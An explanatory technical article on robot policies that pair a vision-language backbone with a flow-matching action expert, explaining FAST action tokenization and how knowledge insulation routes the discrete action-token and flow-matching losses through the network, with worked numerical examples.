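# Discrete action-token losses as a training signal for the language backbone of gradient-insulated robot policies

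## Robot policies with a language backbone and a separate action expert

A robot policy maps what a robot observes to commands for its motors. Since 2023, many research groups have built policies from vision-language models, which are neural networks pretrained on images and text from the web that can, for example, answer a written question about a photograph. Further training on recorded robot demonstrations turns such a network into a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put away the dishes" and outputs movement commands. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the approach to RT-2, a July 2023 system that wrote robot actions as text tokens.

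A network built to predict the next word is poorly suited to producing precise joint angles fifty times a second, so many recent policies have two parts. The pretrained vision-language model, or backbone, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's internal features and produces continuous movements by flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa describe as the current default in frontier systems. The expert usually starts from random weights, while the backbone starts from weights that already encode a great deal about objects and words, so developers have to decide which training signals may change the backbone. One common choice is to block the expert's signal from reaching the backbone and train the backbone to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. It is much less clear how predicting these tokens affects features that originally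 represented images and language.

### What the backbone computes

A vision-language model processes text and images as tokens. A text token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and an image token is a small square patch of the image. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The language model inside π0, the first policy of the family discussed below, has 18 layers and uses vectors with 2,048 entries. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. Here, a feature is a pattern or direction in hidden states that correlates with something identifiable, such as a cup in view.

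Information moves between positions through attention. At each layer, the network computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. This is written softmax(QKᵀ + A)V, where the mask A excludes certain pairs of positions. Attention lets the position of the word "cup" take in content from the image patches that show the cup.

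After its last layer, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next token. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The same loss applies to any discrete symbols, and it is called an action-token loss when the symbols stand for pieces of a movement.

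To reduce a loss, training computes its gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. This calculation runs backwards through the operations that contributed to the loss, so the loss can change only the weights that the calculation reaches. A stop-gradient operation blocks the backward calculation where it is inserted, without changing the forward calculation.

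### Action chunks and flow matching

Most current manipulation policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, all at once. This keeps the movement consistent over time and limits how much errors build up. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used chunks of 50 commands. Each command held 18 numbers, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. On a robot running at 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second, and the robot carried out the first half before the policy computed a new chunk.

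Flow matching produces all these numbers without tokens. Take a correct chunk a from a demonstration and a chunk ω of the same shape filled with random noise. Choose a number τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The mixture x is pure noise ω at τ = 0 and the demonstrated chunk a at τ = 1. As τ increases, x moves in a straight line from ω to a at the constant velocity a − ω. The expert receives x, τ and the backbone's features and predicts the flow, which is this velocity or its negative, depending on the sign convention. Training minimises the flow-matching loss, which is the squared difference between the expert's prediction and the flow.

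Papers differ on the sign of the flow target. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, set it to ω − a, while Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, use a − ω with the same mixture of noise and action. Either sign works if the run-time rule matches it. The π0 paper gives the target as noise minus action, but its run-time rule adds the predicted flow as τ rises from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this would move the chunk away from the action, so an implementation has to flip one of the signs.

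For example, if the correct joint command is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.15. The velocity from noise to action is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the interval gives −0.15 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.6, which is the correct command.

One such jump is rarely enough with a trained network. The paths between many different pairs of noise and action pass through the same x at the same τ, and the network minimizes the squared error by outputting the average of their velocities. *Better Source, Better Flow* (2026), a paper on flow matching in general, gives this averaging as the reason the learned paths curve even though each training path is straight. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right. From pure noise, the average may point between them, into the cup. After a small step,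 x is closer to one side, so the average shifts that way and the path bends towards a demonstrated movement. π0 takes ten steps of size 0.1.

Those ten steps take little time because the backbone runs only once per chunk. The images, the instruction and, in many designs, the robot's joint positions form the prefix, the part of the sequence that comes before any action token. The backbone processes the prefix and stores its keys and values at every layer, and the expert attends to this key-value cache at each step. On a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for encoding the images in π0, 32 for the pass over the observation and 27 for all ten flow steps together.

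The cache is also the expert's only source of information about the scene and the instruction. At τ = 0 the mixture contains no information about the right movement, so the expert must rely on the cache to determine which object to reach for. The π0 training procedure samples small values of τ more often than large ones. The paper bases this choice on the hypothesis that predicting the average action from an observation is hard, because an observation narrows down the right action far more tightly than a caption narrows down an image. If so, training puts most weight on the cases in which the expert depends most on the backbone.

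### From π0 to knowledge insulation

The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed the models in which the problem addressed here arose. π0, released in October 2024, joined PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to a new action expert with 300 million parameters. Training was coupled, meaning that the flow-matching loss trained both parts, with its gradient passing from the expert through the attention layers into the backbone. Coupled training on more than 10,000 hours of robot data produced policies that could fold laundry and assemble boxes.

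In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that π0 often ignored language instructions in experiments with DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. In an example from Driess and colleagues, a robot told to put a spoon in the bin grasps a piece of trash instead. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) hypothesizes that gradients from the untrained expert disturb the backbone's processing of language, so the model first picks up other correlations in the data.

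π0-FAST, of January 2025, did without the expert. Pertsch and colleagues turned each chunk into FAST tokens, made by a frequency transform, rounding and byte-pair compression, and trained the backbone to predict them as if they were text. To make room in the vocabulary they overwrote its least-used tokens. The resulting policy matched π0 after a fifth of the computing time in training and followed instructions more closely on DROID. It was slow to run, however. A one-second chunk took about 750 milliseconds, against about 100 for π0, because the model had to generate 30 to 60 tokens one after another, each with a pass through a language model of 2 billion parameters. The delay did no visible harm on the static tasks in that paper, but it leaves little room for movements that must react quickly.

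The next model, *$\pi_{0.5}$*, still used discrete tokens for training but returned to a separate expert for control. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) first trained the backbone for 280,000 steps on discrete tokens alone, a mixture of text, object locations and FAST tokens. They then attached a randomly initialised expert and trained for 80,000 more steps on the sum of the token loss and ten times the flow-matching loss. At run time, π0.5 first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then produces the action chunk in ten flow steps.

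Knowledge insulation, which Driess and colleagues published in May 2025, merged the two stages. In this insulated training, both losses apply from the start, and a stop-gradient in the attention layers prevents the flow-matching loss from updating the backbone. The full recipe also includes captioning, question answering and similar data. FAST tokens are used only during training, and the action expert alone controls the robot. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, an independent review, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) present this history as three successive solutions to one problem, the loss of language following in π0.

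The recipe has stayed in use. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a later model from the same company that keeps the recipe but has a larger backbone and an 860-million-parameter expert. *LabVLA* (2026), on robots for scientific laboratories, applies it to a different vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and after training removes the part that predicts FAST tokens. Hancock and colleagues dispute that insulation should be the default.

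### Two questions about the backbone

*FineART* (2026), a paper on two-armed manipulation, specifies that knowledge insulation shields the backbone only from the continuous action loss. The discrete action loss still reaches it in full, so the backbone is not cut off from motor control, as the name might suggest. Driess and colleagues argue that stopping the gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, because its activations must "contain enough information to infer the actions". Physical Intelligence says the tokens equip the backbone with "representations for motor control".

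Neither phrase specifies the form of that information. The backbone might represent the coming movement as facts that could be put into words, such as which object is involved, which side it is on, and how far away it is. It might also represent the movement in a form much closer to the action tokens, which encode the shape of joint trajectories. Hancock and colleagues note that researchers still poorly understand how continuous experts influence the representations they use. The same is true of the influence of the action tokens, whose loss trains the backbone in place of the expert's gradient.

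A backbone feature is language-readable if some stated test recovers its content in words. The choice of test matters because a model may answer questions about a scene correctly even when a particular hidden state is hard to translate into words. A motor code is a backbone feature that encodes the upcoming movement in a form not tied to any word.

When a robot arm is about to reach for a cup on its left, one possible feature in the backbone represents "left". It is active when the instruction contains the word or the cup is on that side of the image. A vocabulary projection, which shows which output tokens an internal vector makes more likely, returns "left" and its near synonyms for this feature. Another possible feature tracks how far the elbow joint will swing slowly out and back over the next second, a quantity English has no word for. Training the backbone to predict FAST tokens favors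 such a feature because the tokens describe each joint's motion as a sum of waves, and the slow waves carry the overall shape of the movement.

A backbone could hold both "left" and the elbow's swing in the same hidden state, along different directions. It could hold only "left", in which case the action expert would have to compute the swing. If training removed "left" and kept only the swing, the robot might still reach the cup. The backbone could also hold neither, which would give the expert little information to use. Motor codes and the ability to answer questions in good English can therefore coexist in a backbone, so finding one does not show that the other is absent.

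Word features and a motor code are also easy to confuse in an experiment. A linear probe, which is a linear model fitted to hidden states, may predict the direction of the coming movement very well from the "left" feature alone. Evidence for a motor code therefore has to show movement information beyond what the word features explain. Vocabulary projection can also mislead in these models because their vocabulary includes action tokens. A vector may project onto an action token, which is a label in the output vocabulary but not a word.

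Reading a robot policy's backbone reveals what the robot is about to do only to the extent that the features behind the movement can be translated into words. If the action-token loss has moved part of the plan into motor codes, the readable part may look complete but omit what steers the arm.

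## How FAST turns a movement into tokens

Earlier token-based policies mostly used per-step binning. This method divides each number's range in the training data into equal intervals, usually 256, and represents the number by the index of its interval. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open policy built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, both used it. A chunk of H commands with D numbers each becomes H × D tokens, so one second of seven-number commands at 20 commands a second takes 140 tokens. Binning is precise enough for control. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a command of 1.0 is decoded as 0.9961. Binning's weakness is in training at the high command rates that dexterous robots need.

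### Why binning teaches little at high command rates

Suppose a joint moves steadily from 0 to 0.6 over one second, on a scale from −1 to 1 with 256 bins. At five commands a second, the bin numbers are 128, 147, 166, 185 and 204. At 50 commands a second, they begin 128, 129, 131, 132, 134, and each is one or two above the last. During training, the network is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, so at the higher rate it can come close to the right answer by adding one or two to the joint's previous token. A network that has learned only this rule has a loss of at most about 0.69 per token without using the images or the instruction, compared with 5.5 for guessing uniformly among the 256 bins.

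According to Pertsch and colleagues, the learning signal from a token is proportional to the information it adds to the tokens before it. For a smooth movement, that information shrinks towards zero as the time steps get shorter. They tested this on a toy problem by training a small transformer to predict a smooth curve through four random points, with the curve sampled at 25 to 800 steps. With binning, the error was low at coarse sampling and rose steeply as the sampling became finer, until the network only repeated the first value. The curves were equally complex at every sampling rate, so the tokens must have caused the failure. When the same kind of network predicted compressed tokens instead, its error stayed low at every sampling rate.

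In a policy with a pretrained backbone, this affects what the backbone learns as well as the speed of training. The action-token loss can improve the backbone's use of the scene only where the earlier action tokens don't fully predict the next one. At 50 commands a second, most binned tokens can be predicted almost entirely from the tokens before them.

### From a chunk to a list of integers

FAST, short for Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization, removes this redundancy before training, much as the JPEG format does for photographs. It begins by normalising each dimension of the action, such as one joint or the gripper:

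a′ = 2(a − q₁)/(q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

Here q₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in the training data, so most values fall between −1 and 1. If the scale used the minimum and maximum instead, a few extreme readings could stretch it.

The next step is a discrete cosine transform, or DCT, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of cosine waves. FAST applies it to each dimension separately, along time. For a chunk of H values a₀ to a_(H−1), the coefficient of wave k is

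C_k = s_k Σ a_t cos(π(t + ½)k/H)

where the sum runs over the time steps t, s₀ = √(1/H), and s_k = √(2/H) for every other k. The coefficient C₀ is proportional to the average value over the chunk. C₁ measures how far the values follow half a cosine wave, which starts high and ends low. Higher coefficients measure faster waves.

Take a joint with the normalised commands (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The values sum to 1.2 and s₀ is 0.5, so C₀ = 0.60. For k = 1 the four cosines are 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924, and

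C₁ = 0.707 × (0 × 0.924 + 0.2 × 0.383 − 0.4 × 0.383 − 0.6 × 0.924) ≈ −0.446

C₁ is negative because the joint moves up while the wave moves down. The four commands are now four coefficients, C₀ to C₃, with values of about (0.60, −0.45, 0, −0.03). The first two contain nearly all the information about the movement.

FAST then multiplies each coefficient by a scale, 10 by default, and rounds to the nearest integer. In the example, scaling gives (6.0, −4.46, 0, −0.32), and rounding gives (6, −4, 0, 0). Only the rounding deliberately discards information. Decoding divides the integers by 10 and adds up the waves again, which gives about (0.04, 0.19, 0.41, 0.56) instead of the original (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6). Rounding shifts each coefficient by at most 0.05, and because this version of the transform preserves total squared error, the root-mean-square error of the decoded commands cannot exceed 0.05.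 A larger scale would reduce the error but leave more nonzero integers to encode.

Rounding also removes small details of a movement. In a chunk of 50 commands, a pure wave of amplitude A has a coefficient of 5A, or 50A after scaling, so any ripple with an amplitude below 0.01 rounds to zero. The training target therefore keeps the overall course of the movement but loses most of the small tremors in the demonstrator's hand.

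Because of the factor √(2/H), the low-frequency coefficients for the same second of movement grow with the square root of the number of samples. A robot that records 50 commands a second gets integers about three times as large as one that records five. Identical movements can therefore have different tokens on different robots, even after normalisation.

### Flattening and byte-pair encoding

A real action has several dimensions, so the rounded coefficients form a table with one row per dimension and one column per frequency. Add to the example a gripper that stays at 0.5 throughout. Its only nonzero coefficient is C₀ = 1.0, which becomes 10, and the table is:

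| Dimension | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FAST reads this table column by column, which gives 6, 10, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The average position of every dimension comes first, then the slowest wave of every dimension, and so on. Reading row by row would list all of the joint's numbers before any of the gripper's. Pertsch and colleagues chose the column order because predicting the overall shape of the movement first made the robot's behaviour more stable.

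Byte-pair encoding, which language models also use to build their vocabularies from fragments of words, then shortens the list. It starts with one symbol per distinct integer and repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in the training data with a new symbol. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which was 1,024 in the experiments on single datasets. If the first merge joins two zeros and the second joins two such pairs, the example becomes 6, 10, −4, [0 0 0 0], 0. If 6, 10 is also common, a later merge gives [6 10], −4, [0 0 0 0], 0, which reduces the eight integers to four tokens. This step loses no information, since each token expands back into the integers it replaced.

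The merges are the only part of FAST learned from data. Pertsch and colleagues report that fitting them to a new dataset takes seconds to minutes. They also released FAST+, a ready-made tokenizer fitted to about one million one-second action chunks from single-arm, two-armed and mobile robots.

In *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that FAST's released code merges bytes instead of whole integers, as the FAST paper describes. The code stores each integer as a text character, and characters outside the basic set of 128 take more than one byte. A token can therefore end partway through an integer, with the rest in the next token.

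### When tokens do not decode

FAST can encode any demonstration, but it can't always decode a network's output. The tokens must expand to exactly H × D integers, and nothing guarantees that they will. In the example, a sequence that expands to seven or nine integers does not fit the table. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes FAST decoding as a partial function because some token sequences correspond to no movement. When decoding fails, FAST's released code sets every coefficient to zero, which puts each command at the midpoint between its two percentiles. If the commands are velocities, the robot stays roughly still for that chunk.

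When a decoded sequence has the wrong number of integers, *ActionCodec2* (2026) adds zeros to the end of a short one or trims the end of a long one. This changes the movement little because the last integers belong to the highest frequencies and are mostly zero. Lee and colleagues instead prevent the error during generation by ruling out any token that would make the correct number of integers unreachable.

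Decoding failures complicate comparisons between FAST and binning. Liu and colleagues trained otherwise identical policies with each method. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, FAST succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and binning in 14.4%. Binning did better on three other simulated benchmarks, by 39.5% to 24.0% on RoboMimic, 14.5% to 7.1% on MetaWorld and 27.7% to 13.2% on RoboCasa. Liu and colleagues attribute FAST's poor results to sequences that would not decode. In *ActionCodec* (2026), which repairs such sequences by padding and trimming, a FAST policy with a backbone of 2.2 billion parameters reaches 90.6% on LIBERO. The two set-ups differ in many other ways, so the gap between 23.0% and 90.6% does not measure the effect of the repair.

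An insulated policy avoids the problem because its action expert produces the commands, and FAST only has to encode correct action chunks for training. Results from using FAST to control a robot are therefore indirect evidence of how well it works as a training signal.

### Compression and training results

Pertsch and colleagues counted tokens for one-second chunks from four datasets, at settings where binning and FAST reconstruct the movement about equally well:

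| Dataset | Numbers per command | Commands per second | Binning tokens | FAST tokens | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 | 1.75× |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 | 3.6× |
| Table bussing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 | 5.0× |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 | 13.2× |

The binning count is the product of the second and third columns. The FAST count depends little on the command rate. DROID and table bussing need almost the same number of tokens, and shirt folding needs about twice as many because it uses two arms. Pertsch and colleagues conclude that the count, roughly 30 tokens per arm per second, approximates the complexity of the movement. Other groups find similar compression. *ActionCodec* gives an average of 24.3 tokens for a one-second LIBERO chunk of 20 commands. For 32-command chunks on the same benchmark, Liu and colleagues count 44.2 FAST tokens against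 224 with binning.

FAST improved training most on the tasks where it compressed actions most. Policies trained on binned tokens made no progress on table bussing or shirt folding, while FAST policies learned both tasks. Switching OpenVLA from binning to FAST+ also improved its shirt folding considerably, so the benefit does not depend on one backbone. On DROID, FAST produced a policy that could carry out simple tasks in unfamiliar rooms at three universities without further training, a result that earlier work on that dataset had not reported.

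To separate the contributions of the two compression steps, Pertsch and colleagues removed byte-pair encoding and trained on the rounded coefficients directly. The policies did worse than with full FAST but better than with binning. The transform alone helps because it concentrates the movement in a few informative integers. But it also leaves hundreds of zeros to predict, which dilute the signal much as near-copies do in binning.

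Compression thus changes what the network must learn to lower the loss. The first FAST token of a chunk has no earlier action token to copy, so the network can predict it only from the prefix. How much of the prefix it needs depends on the type of command. If commands are absolute joint positions, the average position over the next second is close to the current one, so the robot state in the prefix already gives a good guess. If commands are joint velocities, as in the DROID policy, the robot state doesn't give such a good guess, because the sign of the first coefficient depends on where the arm is about to go, and therefore on the objects and the instruction.

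### Words and movements in one output layer

The backbone can predict FAST tokens only if its vocabulary has entries for them. PaliGemma, the backbone of π0-FAST, has 257,152 entries. According to Google's *Gemma explained*, 256,000 of them come from the text tokenizer, 1,024 represent coordinates in an image, and 128 describe the outlines of objects. The released code assigns FAST token number t to entry 257,023 − t. Tensor Auto's *Source code for opentau.datasets.grounding.tokenizer_utils* (2026) places PaliGemma's coordinate tokens at entries 256,000 to 257,023. An action vocabulary of 1,024 tokens therefore overwrites exactly the coordinate tokens, in reverse order, and a larger one also overwrites entries at the end of the text vocabulary.

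Pretraining already gave each of those entries a vector associated with a position in an image, so FAST token 0 starts with the vector of the last coordinate, whatever movement it encodes. Training on robot data has to overwrite the old association. A backbone that also learns to predict object locations, as π0.5 does, would need to use other entries for its coordinate tokens or distinguish the two uses from context. Some developers avoid reusing entries. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the indices of its own learned action tokenizer to the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL.

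Pertsch and colleagues encode the robot's current state differently from its movements. They bin each joint reading into 256 intervals and write the bin numbers as ordinary digits in the text prompt. Simple binning is good enough for the state because it is an input that the network never has to predict. The state therefore uses tokens that keep their ordinary meaning in text, while the coming movement uses vocabulary entries whose original text meanings are irrelevant to it.

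At the output, words and action tokens compete directly. The network compares the final hidden state h with a vector u_v for every entry v and computes

p(v) = exp(h · u_v) / Σ_w exp(h · u_w)

where the sum runs over all entries w, text and action alike. To give the correct action token a probability of 0.9, the hidden state at that position has to match that token's vector much better than it matches any word's. The loss therefore moves hidden states and action vectors towards each other in the same space that the network uses for words. Nothing in the formula requires the action vectors to end up near words with a related meaning.

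### What a single FAST token stands for

FAST tokens have less stable meanings than the word fragments in a language model, which usually keep some meaning from one sentence to the next. A FAST token records integers but not which joint or frequency they belong to, which depends on how many integers came before. In the example, −4 in third place means the joint rises slowly. The same token in fourth place would describe the gripper, and in fifth place it would describe a faster wave in the joint's movement. A merged token such as [−4 0] covers both the joint and the gripper, and one whose integers cross the end of a column also mixes frequencies.

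The number of integers per token also varies. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) used π0-FAST with chunks of ten commands and eight dimensions. Each chunk's 80 integers became 8 to 36 tokens, including two end markers, so the average number of integers per token ranged from two to thirteen across chunks.

Chan and Kao also tested how much the early tokens determine the direction of a movement. They placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to put "the block" in the bowl. They then replaced the first tokens of its action sequence with tokens for a movement towards one of the blocks and let the policy generate the rest. With one token replaced, the robot took the intended block in 38% of trials, not far above the 25% expected by chance. With two replaced, it did so every time. When they moved the two-token window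 later in the sequence, the robot still picked up a block but more often the wrong one. The direction of a reach is thus encoded near the start of the sequence, as the column order implies, usually across more than one token.

A direction in words also has no fixed translation into tokens. To turn "left" into FAST tokens, Chan and Kao first had to convert it into joint velocities using the arm's current pose. If the elbow is bent differently, the same leftward movement requires different joint velocities and so different tokens. The link between words and tokens is closer on robots whose commands specify the hand's position, because "left" then corresponds mainly to one dimension. Even then, the token depends on the movement's speed and on which integers the merges joined.

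Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct token. A prediction that decodes to almost the correct movement therefore gets the same loss as one that sends the arm the other way, if both give the correct token equal probability. Because the loss doesn't reflect how similar tokens are, the backbone has to learn this from the situations in which they occur.

This limits what vocabulary projection can recover. If a hidden state in the backbone projects onto a FAST token, one can look up the integers it encodes. To turn them into a movement, one also needs their position in the sequence, the robot's normalisation and, for joint commands, the robot's pose.

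## How the two losses are routed through the network

An insulated policy trains on two losses at once, but only the token loss updates the backbone. Driess and colleagues implement this in the attention layers, using a mask to control which positions each position can read in the forward pass and a stop-gradient to control which weights each loss can update in the backward pass.

### The combined loss

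For one training example, the loss is

L = −Σ m_j log p(s_(j+1) | s₁, …, s_j) + α m_act ‖(ω − a) − f(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the positions j in the token sequence. Training averages L over examples, noise samples ω and flow times τ.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, where s₁, s₂, … are the tokens and p is the probability that the backbone gives to the correct next token. m_j is 1 where the backbone should learn to predict the next token and 0 elsewhere, for example within the images. Words and FAST tokens share this sum, so the formula gives a word in a caption the same weight as a piece of a movement.

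The second term is the flow-matching loss, which compares the expert's prediction f(x) for the noisy chunk x with the flow ω − a. The notation f(x) omits the prediction's other inputs, τ and the backbone's features. The switch m_act is 1 for examples that contain robot actions and 0 for the rest, and α sets the weight of the flow-matching loss.

With these switches, one batch can mix several kinds of data. A captioned photograph contributes only text, while a robot demonstration contributes FAST tokens and a flow-matching term. If annotators have also labelled the demonstration with its next step, such as "pick up the plate", the loss includes those words too. If such an example has 30 FAST tokens and five text tokens, 30 of the 35 terms that train the backbone come from the movement. The balance over a whole training run also depends on how much captioning and question-answering data the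 developers add.

### What each position can attend to

A training sequence with robot actions consists of the prefix, the correct FAST tokens and the noisy action chunk. The backbone's weights process the prefix and the FAST tokens, and the expert's weights process the chunk. The mask allows the following attention:

| Position | Attends to prefix | Attends to FAST tokens | Attends to expert positions |
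|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | All of it | No | No |
| FAST token | All of it | Itself and earlier ones | No |
| Expert position | All of it | No | All of them |

The mask keeps the two versions of the action apart because each reveals the other. If the expert could attend to the FAST tokens during training, it could lower its loss by decoding them, which recovers the movement up to rounding error, without using the scene. It would then fail at run time, when no correct tokens exist. At τ = 0.9 the noisy chunk is nine-tenths correct action, so if a FAST position could attend to it, the token loss would do little to train the model to work out the movement from the images. The prefix must not attend to either version, since it could pass the information on.

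*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same separation in π0.5. In HybridVLA, an earlier policy that also trains on both kinds of action, the discrete tokens can attend to the continuous ones. Driess and colleagues adapted HybridVLA for comparison and attribute some of its weaker results to this attention pattern.

Attention within the prefix is bidirectional. An image patch that shows a cup can attend to the instruction, so its stored keys and values may depend on whether the instruction mentions a cup. Information about the upcoming movement can therefore be stored at image positions as well as text positions.

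The expert never attends to FAST tokens, so leaving them out at run time doesn't change its input. In the driving policies of Hancock and colleagues, the backbone generates a short rationale and stops at the marker that would open the action tokens, and the expert then produces the trajectory. The tokens take extra time only in training, where Driess and colleagues estimate that using both kinds of output increases computation by about 20%.

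The tokens can still be decoded. *SHAPE* (2026), a paper on learning dexterous manipulation from first-person human data, reports that the FAST tokens its policy generated were invalid for 15% of the robot test windows. On the remaining windows, the position error at the right wrist was 1.4 millimetres larger with the decoded tokens than with the continuous output.

### The stop-gradient

Write b for positions that use the backbone's weights and a for positions that use the expert's. At each layer, the attention weights are

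P_bb = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ + A_b)

[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ] + A_a)

and the attention outputs are

E_b = P_bb V_b

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, A_b and A_a are the corresponding parts of the mask, and sg is the stop-gradient. P_bb holds the attention weights among backbone positions, P_ab holds those from the expert to the backbone, and P_aa holds those among the expert's own positions. P_ab and P_aa come from one softmax, so each expert position's weights over the prefix and the action chunk sum to one. The mask sets the expert's weight on every FAST token to zero.

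Driess and colleagues end their derivation by writing the attention output as P times E. This looks like a slip, because E already contains P and the formula would apply the attention weights twice. Earlier in the paper, they define the output as a linear projection of E, which is the usual form.

The expert's vectors are half as wide as the backbone's, but the queries and keys in both networks have the same size, so the expert can compare its queries with the backbone's keys. The expert has as many layers as the backbone, and the two networks connect only where each expert layer reads from the backbone layer at the same depth.

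In the backward pass, the gradient of the flow-matching loss reaches E_a and, from there, the expert's queries, keys, values and other weights, but it stops at K_b and V_b. The appendix of *FineART* applies the chain rule layer by layer to show that this gradient is exactly zero for every backbone weight. Both stops are necessary, because with a stop only on the keys, the gradient would still enter the backbone through the values.

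For a given set of weights, the forward pass is identical with and without the stop-gradient, so insulated and coupled policies differ only in the weights that training produces. When an insulated batch has no text or FAST targets, no gradient would reach the backbone, so the released *FineART* code can skip the backbone's backward pass.

### Why the loss weight can be 1

In coupled training, the gradients of the two losses add up in the same backbone weights, in proportions set by α. If α is too large, the flow-matching loss dominates the backbone, and if it is too small, the expert trains slowly. With insulation, each weight in the backbone or the expert receives a gradient from only one of the two losses, so Driess and colleagues set α to 1.

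*LabVLA* and *FineART* multiply the expert's loss by ten, as π0.5 does, while Hancock and colleagues use a factor of 1. These factors are hard to compare because *LabVLA* averages its losses over tokens and action values, while Driess and colleagues write theirs as sums. The factor should matter little in an insulated policy. *FineART*, for example, trains with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tenfold larger loss barely changes the expert's steps.

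Gradient clipping can still link the two losses. *FineART* clips the gradient's norm, computed across all weights, to 1.0, so a large flow-matching gradient can shrink the backbone's gradient at that step without changing its direction.

Only the relative weighting of the action-token and text losses still affects the backbone. *FineART* gives the FAST and text losses separate weights and sets both to 1 when it trains on subtasks. In the formula of Driess and colleagues, the token counts and the data mixture determine the balance.

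### An example with one weight in each network

Let the backbone have a single weight w = 0.5 and the expert a single weight u = 0.2. The input is 1 and the expert's target is 1. The backbone computes the feature h = w × 1 = 0.5, and the expert outputs u × h = 0.1. The squared error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Its gradients are

for w: 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.36

for u: 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.90

The gradient is −0.90 for u and −0.36 for w. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so both weights should increase. A stop-gradient on h leaves the gradient for u unchanged and sets the gradient for w to 0.

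The example can also include a token loss on the same feature. The backbone chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one the probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which is 0.62 at h = 0.5. The loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47, and its gradient for w is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. This gradient does not pass through the expert, so the stop-gradient doesn't affect it.

| Losses in use | Gradient for w, coupled | Gradient for w, insulated |
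|---|---|---|
| Flow matching only | −0.36 | 0 |
| Flow matching and tokens | −0.74 | −0.38 |

With insulation and a token loss, w moves in the same direction as it would under the expert's gradient alone, and by nearly the same amount. This change in w also helps the expert. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, u is 0.29 and w is 0.538, so the expert outputs 0.156 instead of the 0.145 it would output if w had stayed at 0.5.

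The two gradients agree here because u is positive. An untrained expert has random weights, so u could as easily be −0.2. The expert's output would then be −0.1, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to w would be 2 × (−1.1) × (−0.2) = +0.44. Coupled training adds this to the token gradient of −0.38, and the sum of +0.06 moves w slightly in the wrong direction. With α = 10, the sum would be about +4.0. In insulated training, the gradient stays at −0.38 whatever the sign of u.

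This is a small, simplified version of the disturbance that Driess and colleagues attribute to a randomly initialised expert. In a real network, the token loss and the flow-matching loss may favour different features, and the token gradient would then be a poorer substitute for the missing flow-matching gradient.

### Where the token gradient lands

The attention equations also determine which features the token loss can change. The following is a derivation from those equations, not an experimental result.

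The movement in the FAST example has four tokens: [6 10], −4, [0 0 0 0], and 0. The first token gives the average positions of the joint and the gripper, and the second makes the joint rise slowly. A network predicts each token at the position just before it, so it predicts [6 10] at the last position of the prefix and −4 at the position that holds [6 10].

Predicting −4 requires information about the scene, which the position that holds [6 10] can get only by attending to the keys and values of the prefix. The gradient of the loss on −4 flows back through those keys and values, at every layer, into the weights that produced them. The gradient of the loss on [6 10] starts at the last prefix position and flows back through the hidden states there and, through attention, into the keys and values of the rest of the prefix.

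The expert's cache consists of exactly these keys and values. Training on the token loss can encode in them whatever information helps predict the tokens, and the expert can use it. The stop-gradient keeps the expert's loss from updating the backbone, but the backbone can still learn about movement from the token loss.

The loss also affects language because the backbone uses the same weights at FAST positions as at words and image patches. When the loss adjusts a weight to improve how the backbone processes an action token, it also changes how the backbone processes the word "cup". The damage to language can be limited only if the same batches include text, or if action tokens and words use different directions in the hidden states.

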